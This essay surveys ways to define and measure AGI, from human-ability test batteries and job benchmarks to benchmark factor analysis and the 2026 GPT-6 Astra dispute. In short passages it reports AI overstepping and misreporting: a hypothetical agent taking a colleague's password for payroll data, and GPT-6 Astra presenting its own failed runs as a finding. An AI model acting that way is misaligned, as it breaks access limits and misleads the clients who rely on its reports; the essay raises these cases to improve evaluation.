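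Removing dangerous material from a model's training data, as a safety measure, would lower its score on an exam about that material. Chollet's formula might show no loss of intelligence, or even a gain, because the model starts with fewer priors and has more left to learn. But the formula also gives a reason to doubt how much protection the removal provides, since a model that learns efficiently may regain most of the skill in a single conversation if a user pastes in a manual containing the removed material.

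## Intelligence as matching human abilities or human work

ARC Prize uses people's results to set a baseline for its games. Other definitions go further and make people the standard for intelligence itself. Under one definition, a machine is generally intelligent if it has the range of mental abilities that people have. Another is based on whether a machine can do the work that people do for a living. In 2025, GPT-5 did fairly well by the first definition and very badly by the second.

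### The structure of human ability

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the research on human tests. That research has already produced a detailed account of intelligence, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who are good at repeating a list of digits also tend to be good at repeating a list of words, so psychologists infer that both tests draw on one memory ability.

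The theory has three levels. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning. Narrow abilities whose scores rise and fall together make up broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge and processing speed. The broad abilities are also correlated with one another, and the top level is the general factor that Boring called intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this approach over the past three decades.

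### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities to machines. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test has ten domains adapted from CHC's broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

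Each domain covers several narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. One theory-of-mind question describes a shopper who picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and asks whether she is likely to know about the mould. The adaptation point comes from a card-sorting test in which the player must work out an unstated rule after being told only "right" or "wrong".

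An evaluator sets tasks like these by hand and judges whether the system can do them. The published questions are only examples, so a developer can't earn 100% just by training a model on them. Two evaluators may give the same system different scores, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
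| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, because it could not retain what it learned from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". In August 2026, their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it gave no AGI scores for the models that people use today.

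### How weights and averages change the total

Hendrycks and colleagues use equal weights but say that other weights could be reasonable. The next table shows the totals under two alternatives. The first suits someone who wants a model for office work with text, and the second someone who wants an assistant that works with the same people for months.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each domain | 27% | 57% |
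| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning; the other six domains share 20% | 39% | 79% |
| 20% each for the three memory domains; the other seven share 40% | 24% | 44% |

GPT-5 is therefore either most of the way to AGI or less than halfway, depending on how the score's components are weighted. Its gain over GPT-4 also varies, from 20 to 40 points.

Fourati objects to the averaging as well as the weights. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a model can score 90% with no long-term memory at all. Fourati replaces the average with a family of means,

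$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the score in domain i. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise weak domains more heavily, and as p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Using an earlier version of the scores, which added up to 58%, Fourati gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

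These low figures depend on how the formula treats a score of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number. If that number were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but the two percentages are on unrelated scales, so the match is weak evidence. The objection to the ordinary average is still a good one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a model with a 90% score and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

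### Depth and breadth

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rating a system separately on depth, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the scheme to the standard levels of driving automation.

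| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each system is given one of these levels and is also classed as narrow or general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow virtuoso. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the emerging level, because a general system counts as competent only if it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks. One of the scheme's principles, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. A system could therefore be AGI without having taken over any jobs.

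This scheme is seriously limited because it has only two values for breadth, narrow and general. A model that can write software, contracts and poems but can't interpret a photograph is neither narrow nor fully general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposes five levels of generality. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how different those tasks are.

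DeepMind's next proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), gives a system a profile across ten cognitive faculties instead of a label. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

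They propose giving an AI system a varied set of private tasks for each faculty. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. Hendrycks and colleagues' score lacks such a human sample. On that score, 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, including calculus and musical rhythm, which few educated adults have done. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean 57% of what a typical educated adult would score.

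A standard based on human percentiles can also be harder to meet than it seems. Burnell and colleagues say a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would score above the median in all ten. Because they are correlated, the true share is larger, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one.

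The framework is still a plan. Its published profiles describe imaginary systems, and half of the faculties lack good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Do human tests measure the same abilities in machines?

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the long record of CHC theory, but that record concerns people. Before psychologists compare two groups on a test, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the same score reflects the same level of ability in both groups. An English vocabulary test doesn't measure verbal ability equally well in native speakers and recent immigrants, and those groups differ much less than a person and a language model do.

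GPT-4 got no points for recognising letters, with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r", yet it got 2 of 3 points for reading comprehension and all 3 for writing. A person who couldn't recognise letters couldn't read, but GPT-4 can because it receives text in chunks, often whole words, rather than as separate letters. Its zero reflects the format of its input and is weak evidence about its grasp of language.

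GPT-4 also got full marks for working memory with text but none for on-the-spot reasoning. In people, the two abilities are correlated, and Fourati cites research that a limited working memory restricts reasoning. That is partly why psychologists find it informative to ask someone to repeat a string of digits. Any computer can store a million digits without being able to reason about them, so the same test is much less informative for a machine. AI systems that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on others, but a shared general factor would not prove that their narrower abilities are the same as those of humans.

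A machine can also pass a test by working around an ability it lacks. For example, an assistant with no lasting memory can answer questions about last week's conversations by pasting them into its input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality, because pasting in old conversations takes a lot of computation and fails when work accumulates over weeks. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, count a workaround that gives the right answer, because their framework covers only what a system can accomplish and not how.

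Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system, including any tools that come with it, because nobody uses the bare model. They concede that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures memory. Giving the human participants the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

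A human test battery is still useful as a checklist. If an assistant can't remember what its user said yesterday, that is a real limitation whatever the cause. The score is harder to justify as a measure of a hidden ability that people and machines share, or as a predictor of how a machine will do on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues suspect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some things most people can do, but they say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice.

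### From abilities to paid work

A more direct way to learn what a machine can do in practice is to test it on practical work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Mollick judges that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition, with gaps harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. But the definition leaves out most jobs, because computer use is only part of them.

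OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI more ambitiously, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties intelligence to prices. By the usual statistics, a nursery worker's care for a child has economic value, but a parent's care for the same child does not. A task may also lose most of its market value once a machine can do it cheaply, so a system could stop qualifying as AGI without getting any worse.

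OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used an even simpler financial test, which is whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such tests because a narrow product can be very profitable, as the iPhone has been. They use another term, "replacement AI", for a system that does almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people.

### Comparing the finished work

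In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of office work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, and OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

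Counting ties as successes inflates these scores. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, loses 40% and ties the rest scores 60%, although it is only as good as the expert. The tasks also come with a full brief, whereas at work people often have to find out what the client wants.

The choice of occupations also affects the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing occupations by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. It omits government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026, despite poor results in software engineering. A benchmark covering the whole economy might rank models differently, and neither choice of fields is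 the correct reading of "valuable".

The Remote Labor Index, a harder test that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first round, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), notes that GPT-5 got an AGI score of 57% on the cognitive battery but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of comparisons in GDPval's first results.

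A freelance project often takes days and ends in several files that all have to work, so one serious weakness can ruin it. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the failures in the index were below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. An average over ten abilities includes partial success, for which a client usually gives no credit.

### How long a task can be

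METR measures work by its length. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. METR has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time t increases:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

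Here h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR found in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It estimated a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. In February 2026, its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours.

An employer cannot rely on a model with a four-hour horizon to do four-hour tasks, since it would fail half of them. If β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks shorter than three minutes. How much of the horizon is usable depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can spot it.

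The estimate also becomes less precise as models improve. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the model solved most of the tasks, leaving few long ones to show where it would start to fail. A time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, so it doesn't include how long the model takes, which would matter to an employer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, for example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

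### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed picking tasks that people do regularly and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job, and AI failed every task. By October, Epoch had a larger collection of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, which it gave to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

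Epoch's staff grade each result against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. Hong and colleagues call this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. They add that 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automating the tasks, since they may have met the easier requirements first.

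New models came out within weeks, and Epoch ran the test again. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a concern for any company that plans to have a model check its own work.

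Epoch's standard is demanding, and its choice of tasks makes the result look a little worse for AI. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch had kept it as one of 12 equally weighted tasks, the leading average in October would have been about 68% instead of 65%, and Epoch could no longer have said that the models failed every task. As a research organisation, Epoch is also an unusual employer, so the results may not carry over to an accounting firm or a call centre.

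### Abilities that people lack

A test battery designed for humans covers only human abilities, which is its main weakness for assessing safety. Psychologists have had no reason to test whether a person can read all of a company's software overnight or work as a thousand identical copies. Burnell and colleagues are certain that AI systems will develop abilities outside their taxonomy, and some systems already sense their surroundings by laser.

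The total AGI score leaves out even some dangers that people can understand. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and one that can carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks. Neither would need some of the abilities that the score counts, such as a sense of rhythm or a memory for films, so a government that waited for a high score could act too late.

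Adding the missing ability to the average wouldn't help much. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version of ExploitBench, which tests turning software flaws into attacks. If hacking were added to the battery as an eleventh domain with equal weight, a model that went from no skill to a perfect score would gain only 9 points, as much as it would for mastering auditory processing. Percentiles also hide extremes, because they stop at 100. A system slightly better than the best human hacker would have the same percentile as one that is a thousand times faster.

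The same gaps distort how much capability a safety measure appears to remove. If a developer removes a model's hacking skills, its AGI score barely changes, even though a security team might have relied on those skills to defend a hospital. If a developer protects users' privacy by stopping a model from storing what they tell it, the model could lose up to 10 points for long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues also separate ability from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. Their profile doesn't cover propensity, so a system that takes reckless risks could have the same profile as a careful one.

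### How the work gets done

Measures of work have a different limitation, because most of them grade the finished product and not how it was made. Suppose two models prepare identical payroll reports. One requests access to the salary records and waits for permission, while the other finds and uses a colleague's password. A GDPval grader, who sees only the reports, would give both the same mark. If the first model ran out of time while waiting, the second would score higher.

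Even an honest mistake can be invisible in the final document. In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a client who read only the write-up might well have believed it.

Some newer tests take conduct into account. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which models must complete a simulated nine-hour day while following an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. An employer still can't tell from a single completion rate whether a model failed a day by leaving work unfinished or by breaking a rule, which may be far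 more serious.

Work also affects people who aren't paying for it. A fraudster would pay well for convincing scam messages, and a measure based on what customers value would count the skill but not the harm to victims. OpenAI's charter also makes autonomy part of its definition of AGI. If a bank requires a model to get a person's approval before each large payment, the model becomes less autonomous, so by that definition it is further from AGI even if it never makes a mistake.

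## Whether the definitions measure one quantity

A newer AI model usually beats an older one on many kinds of test. One explanation is that the tests all measure a single underlying ability. If so, the choice between definitions of intelligence may matter less than it seems to. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the belief in such an ability "intelligence realism" and its rejection "intelligence pluralism".

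Realists hold that intelligence is the same computational process in every system, that scientists can discover this process, and that they can rank animals, people and machines by how closely each approximates it. Legg and Hutter's formula is a clear example of this view because it combines an agent's results in all environments into one number. Pluralists reject all three claims. They hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, that each belongs to the setting in which it developed, and that there is no common standard for ranking them.

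Desert ants illustrate the disagreement. An ant gets home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. The same method would fail in a forest, where an animal does better using landmarks. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, in different ways. Pluralists answer that this common problem exists only in the observer's description. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralists count every strategy that works in its own setting as intelligent, the word applies to every surviving species and explains nothing.

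Someone can also take a middle position, believing that a single process exists but testing each ability separately because no universal measure is practical. Which view people hold affects the risks they worry about. Realists tend to fear a superintelligence that surpasses people at everything, while pluralists tend to worry about particular harms, such as biased decisions in criminal justice.

### How to look for a common factor

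The statistical case for realism goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI models, often with a method called principal component analysis:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't count for more.
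3. Find the set of weights, with squares that add up to 1, that makes the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. These totals are the first principal component.
4. Divide the variance of the totals by the combined variance of all the columns. The result is the share of variance that the component explains.
5. Repeat the search on whatever variation is left to find the second component, and so on.

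In this invented example, four models take two tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −1.66 | −0.24 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −1.02 | 0.39 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 1.02 | −0.39 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 1.66 | 0.24 |

The two tests have a correlation of 0.89. The first component gives both tests equal weight, so it is in effect an overall score, and it explains 95% of the variance. The second component explains the other 5% and is positive for models that are relatively better at mathematics than at coding.

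If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Five unrelated benchmarks would give a share of 20%, so a large share means only that the benchmarks correlate and adds no separate evidence about why they do.

### How much one factor explains

Benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and reports a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

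*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies the method to 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, coding and science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Much of that could reflect progress over time, since later models tend to do better than early ones on every benchmark. Subtracting the score expected for each model's release date reduced the average correlation between benchmarks to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance to 77%.

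Other studies find a weaker factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported that it accounted for 66% of the variance in a sample of 591 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives about half, based on benchmarks created since 2023, with missing scores filled in from similar models. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the factor will account for more of the variance across a few similar benchmarks than across a wide variety.

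*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that the factor has weakened. On the same five benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. The paper attributes the drop to companies specialising. But each group contained only seven models. Saturation could also have a similar effect, because small differences near the top of a test are partly noise. A later figure of 64%, on four benchmarks, comes from only four models, and random scores from so few models would also produce a large first component.

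The paper also reports that the benchmarks are mostly negatively correlated once the general factor is removed, and concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Most of this pattern follows from how the factor is removed. When a component weights five benchmarks equally, each model's leftover scores must add up to zero, so a model that is above expectation on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the leftovers are of similar size, their average correlation will be −0.25. The paper's average of −0.24 is therefore not evidence of a real trade-off.

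### One scale for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale even if they have never taken the same test. It links old and new tests through the models that took both. This is useful because a benchmark that could distinguish between models in 2020 is too easy for today's models, and the older models would have scored zero on a current one.

For model m on benchmark b, Epoch AI assumes an expected score of

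$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and α<sub>b</sub> controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Software estimates all three quantities together from the available results. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

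The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI better separates models in that range, but it will saturate sooner.

The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They assumed that one number can capture a model's capabilities, which they say is "of course not the case", to see how far the simplest approach would go.

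The index, a single number, explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale. GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%, and the median individual benchmark explained 62%. METR had estimated the horizons by another method, so this agreement is what Cronbach and Meehl would want from a measure of a real construct. The index now includes time horizons among its benchmarks, so repeating the comparison would no longer be an independent test.

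The size of a difference between scores is harder to interpret than their order. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, objects that the statistical model sets these intervals, as it does for IQ. Going from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

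### Why scores might rise together

Realists need more than a common factor to show that the tests measure one quantity, because correlated scores can have other causes. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that mental tests would correlate even without a general ability, as long as each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with the other tests. A language model trained on more text learns more chemistry, programming and history, so its scores in all three would rise together even if nothing else connected them.

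Models are also less independent of one another than the people in a psychologist's sample. Companies train them on much of the same text, build on earlier models and try to score well on the same well-known benchmarks. A sample of 591 models is therefore weaker evidence than a sample of 591 unrelated people would be.

Factor analysis can also miss an important ability. The ADeLe Team, researchers who favour a different method, point out that factor analysis can only find abilities on which the tested systems differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so this ability could not explain any difference between them, although its absence limited what both could do.

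The choice of benchmarks matters even more for comparing the definitions. Most of the tests in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* measure success at tasks. The index leaves out preference ratings like LMArena's because it requires scores between 0 and 1, and a test of how many different ideas a model produces would not fit well in a measure of task success. If someone added such a test, it might not correlate with the common factor at all. On NoveltyBench, a Llama model gave more varied answers than one about 400 times its size. Nobody has computed universal intelligence or Chollet's full formula for these models, so the table can't include those definitions either. The common factor is good evidence that many measures of task success correlate with each other, but almost no evidence about whether they correlate with variety, appropriateness or learning efficiency.

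### The second component

In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second has positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights for tests of vision, such as VideoMME (−0.35), and for the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

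The Claudiness component is only borderline significant, but it fits what Anthropic was known to be working on. Epoch uses it to distinguish two explanations of the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability determines performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want them all and developers invest in improving each one. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

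That weakness had gone by June 2026, when an Anthropic model led on FrontierMath Tier 4. Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly, which would fit a contingent world, or its models may have improved in general, which would fit a deep one. The distinction matters for safety because a developer could remove a model's ability to hack without making it worse at everything else in a contingent world, but not in a deep one.

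A single scale works much less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on the early ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, and many models do the opposite, so no single ordering fits both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-axis version was much better than the one-axis version at predicting held-back scores from the rest.

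The evidence for more than one axis is stronger than the evidence for exactly four. Only 6% of the table contained scores, and repeated runs found different axes until assumptions were added, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Still, the failure of the single scale is a serious problem for anyone who defines general intelligence by comparison with people, because a model can be far ahead of a typical adult on one axis and behind on another.

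### Rating what a task demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) choose the abilities first and then rate how much of each a task requires, rather than extracting factors from scores. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty (how unusual a task is and how long it takes).

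Each scale has a written guide with levels from 0 to 5 and above. In an example from the 2025 preprint, a story about a girl who looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it, might need level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. The team had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. They then tested 15 models and estimated each one's abilities from how its success rate fell as the demands rose.

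Abilities and demands are on the same scales, so they can be compared directly. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 in the same three abilities, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. The harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, has demands of around 4 and 5, and the model scored 13.3%. It scored only 59.1% on GPQA because those questions require a lot of scientific knowledge, although their reasoning is easier than in the easy half of OlymMATH. All three tests had been described as measures of reasoning, which helps explain why researchers could disagree about whether the same model can reason.

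The profiles also predict individual results. Given two questions, one that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the system gave a higher chance of success to the one GPT-4o answered correctly 88% of the time, or 85% when the questions came from kinds of task the system had not seen before. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new tasks, the figures for the 15 models ranged from 73% to 85%. Zhou and colleagues report that these predictions were better than those of systems trained on the questions' text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

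The ADeLe Team also used the scales to check construct validity. For 14 benchmarks, they compared the abilities that the designers claimed to measure with those that the questions actually measured. The two lists overlapped by at most 40%, and for nine benchmarks they did not overlap at all. This result depends on the team's criteria for what counts as measuring an ability, and another group might use more lenient ones.

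The ADeLe paper argues that it is inconsistent to say both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their performance is jagged. But both can be true, since a factor that explains half the variance leaves the other half for strengths and weaknesses. Still, predicting success on a new task is a more demanding test than summarising old scores, and ADeLe does it well. The evidence comes from models that are now old and covers only tasks with a right or wrong result. It supports the view that several different things make tasks hard, but it doesn't extend to variety or to how well a reply suits its audience.

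### Was GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent?

In September 2026, people judged the same model by different definitions and reached opposite conclusions. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed over the years and found that no test of AGI was generally accepted.

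Forrester concluded in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra met a definition the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, which put Astra at the first of four stages of AGI. ARC Prize did not consider Astra AGI, despite its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the expert Walsh explains that the benchmark covers only fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and doubts that there will ever be a single test of something general.

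| Definition or test | Was Astra AGI? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's first stage | Yes | Forrester judged that Astra met its earlier definition |
| ARC Prize's definition: learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | No | Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3, but the test covers only part of the definition |
| OpenAI's charter: outperform people at most valuable work | Not shown | 41.4% on AutomationBench; met Epoch's employee standard on no task |
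| Turing's imitation game | No direct data | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test: create something its designers can't account for | No direct data | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | No data | Published scores stop at GPT-5's 57% |

Some of the evidence in the dispute was about a different OpenAI model. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that what several AI systems achieve together doesn't necessarily show what one of them can do.

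More testing could fill the gaps in the table. For instance, an evaluator could test Astra on the ten domains to find out whether it scores 100%. But the result would not show whether Forrester's definition or ARC Prize's is the right one to use.

### Why more evidence may not settle it

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) made a similar argument three months before Astra's release. It groups definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement and argues that they measure different quantities, so a better measurement of one can't correct a measurement of another. It also assesses how suitable each kind is for settling public disputes. The columns below show ratings for whether a definition supplies a clear test, requires breadth, states whether the system must act autonomously, specifies a standard of comparison, and keeps the same meaning over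 time.

| What the definition counts | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing human work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of depth and breadth | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| A full profile of human abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
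| Efficiency at learning skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
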